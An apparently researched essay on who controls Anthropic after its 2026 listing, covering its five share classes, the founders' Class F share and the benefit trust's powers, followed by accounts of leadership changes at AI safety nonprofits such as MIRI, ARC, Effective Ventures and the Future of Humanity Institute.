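In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its leaders extra votes for the first time. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan the following month, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic disclosed the details on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Its shares began trading on November 19.

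The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary investors | One vote a share on general matters, 49.9% of the total however many exist | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
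| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

Both percentages in the table are for shareholder votes on general matters, such as a proposal from a pension fund. Class F and Class A shares count in those votes, and Class T shares do not. The trust's power to fill its own seats on the board is separate, and Class F shares do not count when the trust fills one.

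The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares carry *N* votes between them and the Class F share carries *F*, then *F* must be 50.1 per cent of the total:

*F* / (*N* + *F*) = 0.501, so *F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *N* ≈ 1.004*N*.

With 10 billion Class A shares, the founders' single share has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sells another 5 billion Class A shares, the single share rises to about 15.06 billion votes and the founders still have 50.1 per cent of the total. New shares therefore don't dilute their voting power, as they do for founders with ten-vote shares.

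The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, which it describes as about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4 per cent and the seven together about 10 per cent. If they vote those shares as well, they control at least 55 per cent of the general vote.

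Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before the offering, in a Reuters story that KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*, each would still have over $4 billion. The gift would not reduce the founders' control, because the Class F share is not tied to how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say in how the Class F share votes.

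### When the founders disagree, leave or die

Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. No single member controls it, an important difference from Meta and SpaceX. A majority of the founders who are still members decides how the share votes, so while all seven remain, any four can direct 50.1 per cent of the vote.

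If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes and so have no effect on the result, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if 60 per cent of Class A votes support a proposal, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the total is still 60 per cent in favour. If six remaining founders divided three against three, the public shareholders would therefore decide, though the founders' own Class A shares would still count. This gives the founders good reason to settle their disagreements privately before any vote.

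The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders as members, so five of the seven must leave or die first. That could take decades, far longer than the seven-year limit the Council of Institutional Investors wants. But unlike SpaceX's charter, the rule does not let a founder's children take their parent's place.

Before the rule applies, the number of remaining founders could fall to three. Any two of them would then be a majority and could direct more than half of the general vote of one of the world's most valuable companies. Those two might be Dario and Daniela Amodei. A threshold of four or five would have avoided this, but it would have ended the founders' control sooner.

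Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board divides into three groups of similar size, which serve three-year terms and come up for election in different years. KSL notes that most large American companies have replaced staggered boards like this with yearly elections for all directors, because shareholders wanted directors to be more responsive. Staggered boards are usually meant to stop hostile takeovers. A bidder who buys most of the shares can replace only about a third of the elected directors at each annual meeting, and Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove the rest only for cause, such as misconduct. At Anthropic a bidder would also face the trust, which would still elect most of the board through a Class T share that has no expiry date.

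The founders' lawyers evidently checked how each clause would work if the founders died, a precaution not taken with Mary Baker Eddy's by-laws for Christian Science. They also planned for the trust losing its share. Directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions, but only shareholders could then enforce them.

### Which decisions each side wins

After the offering, the founders can decide any general vote of shareholders, including the elections for the three board seats that the trust does not fill. This ends a guarantee from 2023, when Anthropic created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors so that investors would have a direct voice on the board "into the future". Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that it is a controlled company, the stock exchange's term for one in which a single holder or group elects most of the board.

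The independent trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee, though the trust still has the final say over its own four seats. At OpenAI, by contrast, the attorneys general insisted that only independent directors sit on the equivalent committee.

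The trust can prevail over the founders on decisions that the board can make without a shareholder vote. If the trust's four board seats are filled and all four directors agree, they can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, appoint someone else, and set the policies that executives must follow. They cannot remove him from the board, because he holds a seat that the founders control, and the founders could keep him there. His successor would then answer to a board that included both Dario and Daniela Amodei, a harder version of the problem that Wendy Kopp described at Teach For America.

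Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation normally requires approval by the board and then by shareholders, so the trust's directors can refuse to propose a sale of Anthropic and the founders can vote one down. This mutual veto is probably the structure's greatest strength. A trustee who lost interest in safety could not sell the company to a reckless buyer without the founders' agreement, and the founders could not do so without persuading at least some of the trust's directors or getting rid of the trust.

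The trust's power over the release of a dangerous model is much less clear. Anthropic's filing rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, who has the last word on releasing a powerful model. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board. A board can always give its chief executive an order, so the trust's directors could stop a release if they knew in time and agreed among themselves. Trustees who disagreed with those directors would have to replace them first.

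OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly. Anthropic has a committee of directors for safety and risk, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither an AI researcher. OpenAI's design is therefore better for stopping a single release, although outsiders don't know how well its committee works. Anthropic's is better for replacing directors who go along with bad decisions for too long.

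### Who can end the trust

The designers expected to get something wrong, so they let others change the trust. Morley and colleagues described three routes in 2023:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

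The second route had to close when it did, because trustees who could pick most of the directors could otherwise rewrite their own powers with the agreement of people they had chosen. The first route looks different since the listing. If an ordinary stockholder vote is enough, the founders now control the outcome, so they and the trustees could change the trust even if public shareholders objected.

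The third route has caused the most argument. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and wrote that changes could go ahead without the trustees' consent "if sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree". The required majority was to grow as the trust gained power, but the announcement gave no number. Earlier reports put the threshold at 85 per cent, but no public rule confirms that it still applies. loops found that by October 2026 the certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no power to override the trust at any threshold. It allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholder consented. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

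The listing matters more than the exact figure. Suppose the threshold is still 85 per cent and Class F votes count towards it like any others. Public shareholders would have only 49.9 per cent of the votes, so they could not reach it even if they were unanimous. The founders would have 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. Investors could then no longer use their protection against the trustees without the founders' support.

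Mowshowitz drew a starker conclusion from the filing, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On his reading, the trust lasts as long as either group wants to keep it. The employees' votes would come from Class E stock, not their ordinary shares. Class E stock gives staff a vote on a few specified matters, which Popular AI describes as protections. Stokel-Walker instead emphasizes how many parties must agree before the structure can change at all. The two descriptions are compatible. Getting thousands of employees to vote against the trust would be difficult in a calm year, but much easier in the week after its directors had dismissed a popular chief executive.

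OpenAI's employees had no formal power in 2023, but their open letter still prevailed over the board. Anthropic has given its employees a vote. That could make a revolt more orderly by giving staff a lawful way to object and a question to vote on. It could also let the founders turn a week's anger into a permanent change in the company's rules. A waiting period of about six months between proposing and approving such a change would remove most of that danger. AA gives its groups at least that long before they can alter the Traditions.

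### Too weak or too strong?

The trust's critics disagree about how it will fail. The earliest, writing on AI safety forums, suspected that it was powerless. Shareholders could apparently rewrite or abolish it by a majority of undisclosed size, the trust agreement was secret, and there was no evidence that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. These critics were right that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. But investors now look less likely to overrule the trust than the critics guessed, because Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares and the founders can outvote everyone else. The remaining doubt is whether the trust can overrule the founders. Anthropic has not yet disclosed a case in which directors chosen by the trust defeated them on anything important.

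Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there, worry about the opposite danger in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They call bodies like the trust "mission guardians" and base their warning on the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left the social mission to an independent board that chooses its own members. In their view, the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

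The dispute over Israel shows how this can happen. The independent board pressed the company to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories, and in 2021 the company announced that it would. Several American states then restricted their funds' investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling the ice cream in the territories, outside the independent board's control.

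Fried and Reiter think this kind of risk can explain why Anthropic gave investors a "kill switch", their term for the supermajority's power to remove the guardians. According to Fortune (2026), they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI for the same reason, but they think it has not resolved the tension between mission and profit.

One ice-cream company is a narrow basis for a theory about AI labs, and some harm to investors is to be expected, since a trust that never cost the shareholders anything would not be needed. The other half of the warning deserves more attention. Trustees at Anthropic could dismiss the management for good reasons and see the best researchers leave for a less careful competitor. Something similar nearly happened at OpenAI, when staff prepared to follow Altman to Microsoft. A kill switch does little to prevent that, because shareholders would need time to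 use it and researchers can leave in a day.

The paper also appeared in May 2026, before anyone outside the company knew about the Class F share. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, investors lost the power to remove the trust when the company listed. Those who accepted the trust because they had that power would then have reason to view it differently.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, discussed the listing in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast episode on what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, he argued that leaders who promise to serve everyone affected by a company usually have little incentive to do so, and that the promise mainly frees them from shareholders without making them answerable to anyone else.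 That argument applies to the Class F share, which protects the founders from investors who want profit sooner but does not oblige them to use that freedom for safety. The trust is the only part of the structure that could require them to do so.

Anthropic defends the share by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, since they left OpenAI to build a lab with a stronger emphasis on safety and set up a trust that can dismiss one of them, which neither Zuckerberg nor Musk has done. But like any case for founder control, this one depends on the founders' character. Frazier made a similar point about the trustees when he told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a task was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic is taking both gambles, and they are not fully independent because the founders helped pick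 the first trustees.

The trust and the founders can still check each other to some extent, even though their views overlap. The trust's directors could resist a founder who became reckless, and founders who care about their legacy could resist a careless trust. The arrangement fails if both groups go wrong in the same way at once, for instance by coming to believe that Anthropic must win the race against its rivals. Neither the public nor any regulator has a board seat or a veto to stop them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have that role at OpenAI only because OpenAI began as a charity, which Anthropic never was.

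### An office in waiting

In Weber's terms, Anthropic has created an office but postponed handing power over to it. The trust has a written purpose, fixed terms and a way to replace its members, and it does not depend on any one trustee. In 2026 it reached its full formal power, the majority planned in its phased design. That year the founders also received extra votes for the first time, which they keep as long as three of them remain. Without those votes, their combined stake would have given them only a limited voice once the public could buy shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out.

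This reverses Anthropic's 2023 reasoning that checks should grow with the company's effect on society. The founders took their new power from other shareholders, not from the trust, so the formal check on them is no weaker on ordinary business. But they can now resist the trust's directors from a secure position, and they may be able to overrule the trust altogether. The design first fixes authority in seven people and may later pass it to an office. If the founders leave the trust alone until five of them have gone, authority will pass to the trustees, and Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage. If they turn against the trust before then, the transfer may never happen.

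The answers to the five questions therefore depend on when one asks them:

| Question | While the founders' share lasts | After it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the founder? | Four directors chosen by the trust can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the founders can keep him on the board | The trust's directors can dismiss any chief executive, and shareholders elect the other directors |
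| Who chooses the successor? | The board, with a majority elected by the trust if it has filled its seats | The same |
| Who can change the rules? | The founders and the trust's directors together for most changes, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees for the trust itself | The trust's directors and the public shareholders together, and perhaps a large enough majority of shareholders without the trustees |
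| Who gets information independently of the founder? | The trustees can request it, but the company supplies it and can withhold some | The same |
| Would staff and funders comply? | Nobody has tested this | Nobody can know |

Anthropic has begun to publish more information. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which Daniela Amodei promises will appear every year, assesses the company against its charter and ends with a commentary from the trust. Publishing it yearly goes beyond what Delaware law requires. If the trust disagreed with management, it could use the commentary to tell the public, which would be more practical than dismissing directors. Publishing the trust agreement would help even more, because outsiders could then see what it takes to abolish the trust.

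The last question is easier to answer for funders. Public shareholders cannot withdraw the money they paid for their shares, and Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so its board could survive a hostile reaction from investors for some time. A supplier of computing power could still cause serious trouble, as Microsoft could have done at OpenAI.

The staff are harder to predict. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that mixes effective altruists with people attracted by the listing, and a bitter split with parts of the safety movement that helped create the company. Staff who joined for the mission might support the trust's directors against a founder if the directors had a good case about safety, while those who joined for the shares would consider the share price.

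The other six founders would probably have the most influence on both groups. The founders have already left one employer together, and they now have a legal reason to act as a group. Before dismissing Dario Amodei, the trust's directors would need to persuade at least some of the other founders.

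## Changing leaders at AI safety nonprofits

An AI safety nonprofit has no shares, so its founder cannot control it through shareholder votes as Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. A founder usually keeps influence through a seat on a board that picks its own members, or because the founder's ideas attracted the staff and donors. Several of these nonprofits have changed their chief executive more than once, but it is harder to tell whether the new chief executive is really in charge.

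### New managers, same thinkers at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of these organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher best known for arguing that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, co-founded it in 2000 and has been its leading thinker ever since. Other people have done most of the managing. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director until 2015, when Nate Soares took over after about a year on the research staff. The handover was friendly. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, Soares wrote that MIRI had improved greatly under Muehlhauser and that he would draw on Muehlhauser's experience.

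The next change of leader took seven years. In 2016, MIRI made Malo Bourgon, a programme analyst, its chief operating officer and second-in-command (MIRI 2016). He gradually took over the work of a chief executive and received the title in October 2023. MIRI said this was partly to "better reflect long-standing realities", since Soares had concentrated on strategy and research for years while Bourgon ran the organisation day to day. Soares became president and stayed on the board, with a central role in setting strategy. Yudkowsky, already a director, became chair of the board.

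When MIRI made Malo Bourgon, a manager, its chief executive, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became chair of the board, which can dismiss Bourgon. Wendy Kopp, the founder of Teach For America, came to regret the same arrangement there. It may do less harm at MIRI, because Bourgon does not compete with Yudkowsky over ideas, but it leaves the chief executive answering to the founder.

Yudkowsky's authority has also survived a serious failure. In 2020 Soares announced that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and by 2023 neither he nor Yudkowsky had found another approach that gave them much hope. Weber thought a charismatic leader who keeps failing loses his followers, but Yudkowsky had long said the problem was extremely hard, so a failed attempt to solve it fitted his message. MIRI kept its thinkers, but it now mostly tries to persuade governments and the public to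 stop the development of superhuman AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book that makes this case.

Bourgon was still chief executive in mid-2026, according to *Malo Bourgon* (Institute for Security and Technology). No public dispute has tested whether MIRI's board would overrule its chair. A chief executive who disagreed with Yudkowsky about MIRI's purpose would probably have to leave.

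### A founder who came back to ARC

Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC does theoretical research on how to explain, step by step, why a neural network behaves as it does, so that developers could predict when it would misbehave. It also started ARC Evals, a project to test whether AI companies' models could do dangerous things. In 2023 the project became a separate nonprofit, now called METR, under Beth Barnes, who had been running it. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he was a technical adviser and board member there but no longer has any role.

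In 2024 Christiano left ARC for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, where he became technical lead. Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who had also worked at OpenAI, took over at ARC. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists him as both researcher and executive director. In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

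ARC operated for about two years without its founder, Christiano, which many founder-led organisations could not do. But its research programme was still largely his, and he returned to the top job when he was available again. He had left for public service, so ARC's board had no obvious reason to refuse. Hilton, who led ARC in his absence, seems to have held the post without gaining the authority that went with it, though he may simply have preferred research to management.

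ARC says its board members are Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. If an ordinary majority decides, Shlegeris and Hoskin could dismiss Christiano only if they agreed. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, so he can judge ARC's work for himself, which few outside directors could do. He also works in the same small field as Christiano and would have to keep working with him after a dismissal.

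Christiano describes himself as a technical adviser to the government institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since September 2026 he has also sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. ARC's three directors, including Christiano himself, have to decide whether these roles leave him enough time and independence. METR, which he also helped to start and which has since left ARC, no longer has this problem and now depends on him less than ARC does. Because METR tests AI companies' models, including OpenAI's, a METR director with a seat at OpenAI would have had a conflict of interest.

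### Effective Ventures and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members think AI is among the greatest dangers people face, and they have supplied much of the staff and funding for AI safety. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were its main founders in Oxford, where they and others registered a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), in 2012.

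The charity later renamed itself Effective Ventures, and one of its projects kept the name CEA. Effective Ventures and its American sister charity were the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The charities employed the staff, held the money and bore the legal risk, while each project had its own director.

Their boards therefore had a lot of responsibility, and two British trustees also worked with a major donor. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

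Eight days after FTX's bankruptcy, Effective Ventures reported the matter to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The trustees excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from discussions about FTX. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on December 19 and published its findings in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) on May 22, 2024.

The Commission found that after the collapse the remaining trustees had acted "diligently and quickly", setting aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity still held from FTX and its affiliates. They had also taken legal advice and cooperated fully. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, or that the charity had failed to manage a conflict of interest over the FTX money.

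It found more serious problems in the years before. The two trustees' roles at FTX made it unclear which organisation they were acting for at any given time. Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise a conflict of interest. New trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The charity had financial rules but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

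Effective Ventures (2024) responded that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing". This wording, which is the charity's own, is fair as far as misconduct goes, but the Commission had also described the charity as unable to spot misconduct reliably.

Three trustees resigned from the British board during the inquiry, including its best-known founder. Two were the trustees with ties to FTX. The third resigned after the charity told the Commission about a safeguarding incident from before that person became a trustee. The Commission did not order anyone to leave.

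Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that its two charities had agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures had hired to examine its relationship with FTX, conducted dozens of interviews and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud.

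Effective Ventures did not publish the details of Mintz's investigation, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. OpenAI handled WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal similarly. Mintz's lead lawyer, a former federal prosecutor, confirmed in a reply to the announcement that the charity had summarised the findings accurately. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the American charity's board in 2023, wrote in April 2024 that she had left over significant disagreements with the board and the movement's leaders about their conduct before and after the collapse. The published findings address the narrower question of who knew about the crime, so they give outsiders little help in judging her complaint.

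### Breaking up the parent

Replacing the trustees did not change the structure that had caused the difficulty. In November 2023 the British trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation and take on no new ones. Zachary Robinson, then head of the American charity, said FTX had made the disadvantages of centralisation much clearer. A scandal at one project could damage the others, and all of them shared the legal risk. Someone replying to the announcement also pointed out that part-time volunteer directors could hardly oversee so many projects, each with its own chief executive. Another senior manager said the Charity Commission had not encouraged the break-up.

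Effective Ventures expected the spin-outs to take one to two years. The Centre for the Governance of AI left in November 2024, followed in February 2025 by Forethought, the research group where MacAskill now works. 80,000 Hours left in March and Non-Trivial, a programme for teenagers, in April. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced its own departure in January 2024 in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, but was still part of Effective Ventures in early 2026, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*. By contrast, EA Funds, which makes grants to small projects, has been preparing to merge with CEA.

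According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the parent organisation, Effective Ventures, expects to wind down in 2026 or later. Its income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025. Its three trustees are L. Quirk, P. Gruban and E. Rose, and only existing trustees vote on new ones. If one trustee opposes a resolution, the board usually postpones it for further discussion.

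CEA had changed leaders several times, and its latest change followed an unusually careful procedure. Max Dalton stepped down as executive director in early 2023, and Ben West ran the organisation in the interim. A search committee, which included neither MacAskill nor Ord, considered hundreds of people and recommended Robinson. The boards of both charities unanimously accepted the recommendation (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*, 2023), and he started in February 2024.

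But the committee came from a small circle. Its members were Dalton, the previous head; Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours; and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, the charities' main funder. Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy before he ran the American charity, and the directors who approved him had been working with him there. He may well have been the best candidate, and insiders did better than outsiders in Bridgespan's survey. The procedure removed the founders' influence but did not bring in anyone with a different view of the movement.

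CEA seems to have recovered under Robinson. It reported 1,596 people at its London conference in 2025, more than at any earlier one, and planned for growth of 10 to 15 per cent in 2026. Quick action by trustees and a long break-up probably helped it survive the loss of a donor, a founder and part of its board. Most of the movements in Weber's and Michels's books fared worse, though it is not yet clear what CEA will do with a board of its own.

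### The Future of Humanity Institute never had a second director

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with money from the computing entrepreneur James Martin. It studied subjects that few academics took seriously at the time, such as human extinction and superintelligent AI. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the institute famous. The institute grew from a director and three researchers to about 40 staff, and Bostrom led it for all 19 years.

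FHI had no board of its own. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and its bank account, but Bostrom had great freedom within FHI. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute gave structure, plans and hierarchy "minimal weight". It hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent. The short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but left few people secure enough to argue with him for long.

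Bostrom tried to shield his researchers from university routine, and he avoided it himself. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* says he worked mostly at night. Tanya Singh, who was at various times his assistant and a senior manager, knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years. By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty that employed him and his researchers.

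In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. By then it had a large grant that it could not fully spend. It had taken 308 emails to get the allowance for one small grant into its account, even after the funder and Oxford had approved it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

The same year Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about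 a year". A board could have received the letter in confidence and acted on it, but at FHI the only people above the director were those he was already in dispute with.

FHI's dependence on its director, Bostrom, became plain in January 2023. He published an apology for a racist email he had sent in 1996, because a critic was about to publicise the email. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When staff asked about FHI's future, the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director, and FHI had no deputy who could speak for it. In August the university concluded that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

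Senior staff tried to save the institute. They considered making Bostrom director of research under a separate chief executive, roughly as MIRI had divided the work. They also discussed moving to an Oxford college or the physics faculty, or leaving the university altogether. None of this happened, partly because staff valued the Oxford name. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

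### Two accounts of the closure

The university has said little. It told Ough that FHI had made an important contribution, but that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after doing so to close the institute. Bostrom says officials told him that the university lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part, and the university has not contradicted him.

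The staff's account is much longer. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former employee Ough spoke to believed the faculty had meant to throttle their work. Several said the worst of it began when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. Some suspected the philosophers had sabotaged the move to physics, but offered no proof.

Former staff also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once managed FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg thinks it put too little effort into university politics and partly failed to replace its informal practices with a proper structure as it grew. He had little reason to invent these criticisms, so they deserve more weight than the suspicions about sabotage.

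The two sides' accounts are reasonably consistent. FHI had become larger than the faculty that hosted it and had earned its reputation from books and ideas, while the faculty valued papers in philosophy journals. A director who was good at university politics might have kept relations good for longer, or moved the institute elsewhere before it lost its staff. Bostrom wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020.

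Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, another research centre in the same faculty, now gives neither side much support. Ough noted in 2024 that the institute had survived with more conventional work, which seemed to count against FHI's management. But Effective Ventures' accounts for the following year record that the institute had also ceased operations.

By the usual test, Nick Bostrom was more accountable than most founders, because his employer, Oxford University, could investigate him, suspend him and end his job. Oxford investigated and suspended him while he was director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and ended his job when it closed the institute. But Oxford had no commitment to FHI's mission, so it had no reason to look for a successor once managing the institute became too much trouble. A nonprofit's own directors can dismiss a founder to save the organisation,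 while a host institution may find it easier to close the organisation than to replace the founder.

FHI's ideas have outlasted the institute. Its former staff work at AI companies, government bodies and newer institutes, and the Centre for the Governance of AI is now independent of both Oxford and Effective Ventures. Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford, and Bostrom continued his research outside the university.

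### Other handovers

Some smaller changes went more smoothly. Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income, lost its chief executive in 2024, soon after it left Effective Ventures. He explained in *Stepping down from GWWC* that he could either commit to another three to five years or hand over the role. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who had already run the organisation during his parental leave, became interim chief executive, and the board began a search. The leave had let the board see how the organisation ran without its leader, under much easier conditions than FHI's eight months without Bostrom.

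The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent large-scale future suffering, including any that AI might cause. Its director concluded that nobody could know whether such work made things better or worse overall. The other researchers on his team agreed, but the remaining staff and the board did not. He wrote in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* that it no longer made sense for him to lead, so he moved to part-time work and two colleagues took over. Unlike at xAI, the board kept the mission and the director gave up the job, which was easier because he agreed that he should.

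80,000 Hours now has two legal entities, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025). It named three initial board members for the entity that runs its services: Konstantin Sietzy of the UK's AI Security Institute, Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy and Anna Weldon of CEA. Lawsen used to work for 80,000 Hours, and Weldon had been on the board of Effective Ventures. The organisation has become legally independent but remains close to the people who oversaw it before.

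The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, had appointed its first chief executive by September 2026, under trustees chaired by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

| Organisation | Latest change at the top | What the founder or last leader did next | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Malo Bourgon, the second-in-command, became chief executive in 2023 | Yudkowsky became chair of the board, Soares president | A board that includes Yudkowsky and Soares |
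| ARC | Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 | Hilton stayed as vice president of research | Christiano, Shlegeris and Hoskin |
| METR | Beth Barnes led it out of ARC in 2023 | Christiano advised it and joined its board, then left both roles | Its own board, separate from ARC's |
| CEA | Zachary Robinson took over in 2024 after an open search | MacAskill left the parent's board and works at Forethought | Effective Ventures' trustees, until CEA finishes leaving |
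| FHI | None | Bostrom was director until it closed in 2024 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy |
| 80,000 Hours | Became independent in 2025 | Its co-founder Benjamin Todd had already given up the chief executive's job | Two boards, one of which began with a member from its main funder |
| Giving What We Can | An insider became interim chief executive in 2024 | The departing chief executive stayed about a month to help | Its own board |
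| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two colleagues replaced the director | He worked part-time on the transition | A board that kept the earlier priorities |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Appointed its first chief executive | It had no earlier chief executive | Trustees under Gillian Hadfield |

No board in the table dismissed a founder against the founder's will. Bostrom came closest, but he lost his post through a university's decision rather than a board's. Most successors were insiders, and most former leaders stayed close to their old organizations. People in a field this small can rarely cut ties completely, since they still share offices, conferences and, above all, donors.

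### When one donor pays for most of it

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder of FHI and of Effective Ventures. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its own staff research possible grants and recommend them.

A funder of this kind can check a founder in ways that a board often can't. The founder has to explain the organisation's results every few years to get more money. The funder can compare the organisation with others, and its staff don't owe their positions to the founder. It can also ask for a say in governance. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that year and voted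 to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. A safety funder's early grant therefore played some part in creating the only board that has dismissed the head of a leading AI lab, although Altman soon returned.

But a funder that admires a founder may use its influence to protect the founder from oversight. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the second grant was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. Sandberg remembers the support as generous and unrestricted. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy also asked the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which staff told Ough was poorly received. The funder could perhaps instead have made a professional chief executive a condition of the grant, which would have addressed the weakness that Cotton-Barratt described three years later.

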